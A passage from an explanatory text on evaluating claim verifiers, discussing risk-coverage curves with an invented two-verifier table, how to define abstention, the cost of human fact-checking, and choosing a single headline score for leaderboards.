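A verifier that reports its confidence can answer more or fewer claims, depending on where its developer sets the confidence threshold. Dixit and Pandey define coverage as the share of claims with confidence at or above the threshold, and risk as the share of wrong verdicts among those claims. Plotting risk against coverage shows how much coverage a user loses by demanding a lower risk. Here are two invented verifiers, tested on the same 100 claims.

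| Claims answered | Verifier C: wrong answers | Verifier D: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 (5%) | 4 (10%) |
| 60 | 6 (10%) | 9 (15%) |
| 80 | 16 (20%) | 12 (15%) |
| 100 | 30 (30%) | 20 (20%) |

C is better for a newsroom that publishes only its safest 40 verdicts, and D is better for someone who needs an answer to nearly every claim. Dixit and Pandey summarise such a curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average error rate over all thresholds. Across the four points in the table, D's average is 15% and C's is about 16%, but the newsroom would be wrong to choose on that basis.

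The plot needs a clear definition of abstention. Dixit and Pandey count "uncertain" as an ordinary third label in their benchmark scores, but in this analysis only answers below a confidence threshold are abstentions. An NEI verdict given with high confidence is an answer, and it can be right or wrong. Errors should also be judged against the evidence the verifier saw. If they are judged against the gold label, lucky guesses will improve the curve just as they improve accuracy.

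*FactReview* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims in scientific papers, uses a variation that plots how many of the problematic claims the system wrongly labels "supported" against how many of the sound claims it correctly labels "supported". This plot is more useful to a reader who mainly wants to avoid trusting a bad claim. The system also has a separate label for claims it could not verify.

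### The cost, and the demand for one number

Having people check claims against evidence is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have one short biography checked, so checking the 6,500 in their larger experiment would have cost about $26,000. Annotators for *Factcheck-Bench* needed 15 to 30 minutes to check an answer of 50 to 150 words, even with software that collected evidence for them. Without the software, a 400-word answer took more than four hours.

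Saving the evidence, stating the scope of the search and publishing S, R and U take almost no extra work. Having people read the evidence takes much more, but a random sample is often enough. A team comparing two drafts of a model could reasonably stop at the three counts and the bounds. A service that publishes verdicts about named people should have someone read the evidence for each doubtful case. Qiu and colleagues likewise recommend a route to human review where the stakes are high.

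A more serious objection is that users want one number. A leaderboard can't easily rank models whose score ranges overlap, and a buyer has to choose one model. If evaluators publish several figures, each developer can also advertise whichever looks best.

An evaluator can meet this demand by choosing one headline score before seeing the results. When a model must keep to a supplied document, S/n is the right score because unsupported claims are errors in that task. For open questions, (S + wU)/n is better if someone has measured w on a sample for each model. Without that measurement, S/n still works as a cautious score, but it favours models whose claims are about well-documented subjects, so the evaluator should report the undetermined share beside it.

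If w were 0.57 for both models in the example, A would score 81.4% and B 80.5%. With 100 claims each, that difference is too small to rank them, so a leaderboard should list them as tied.
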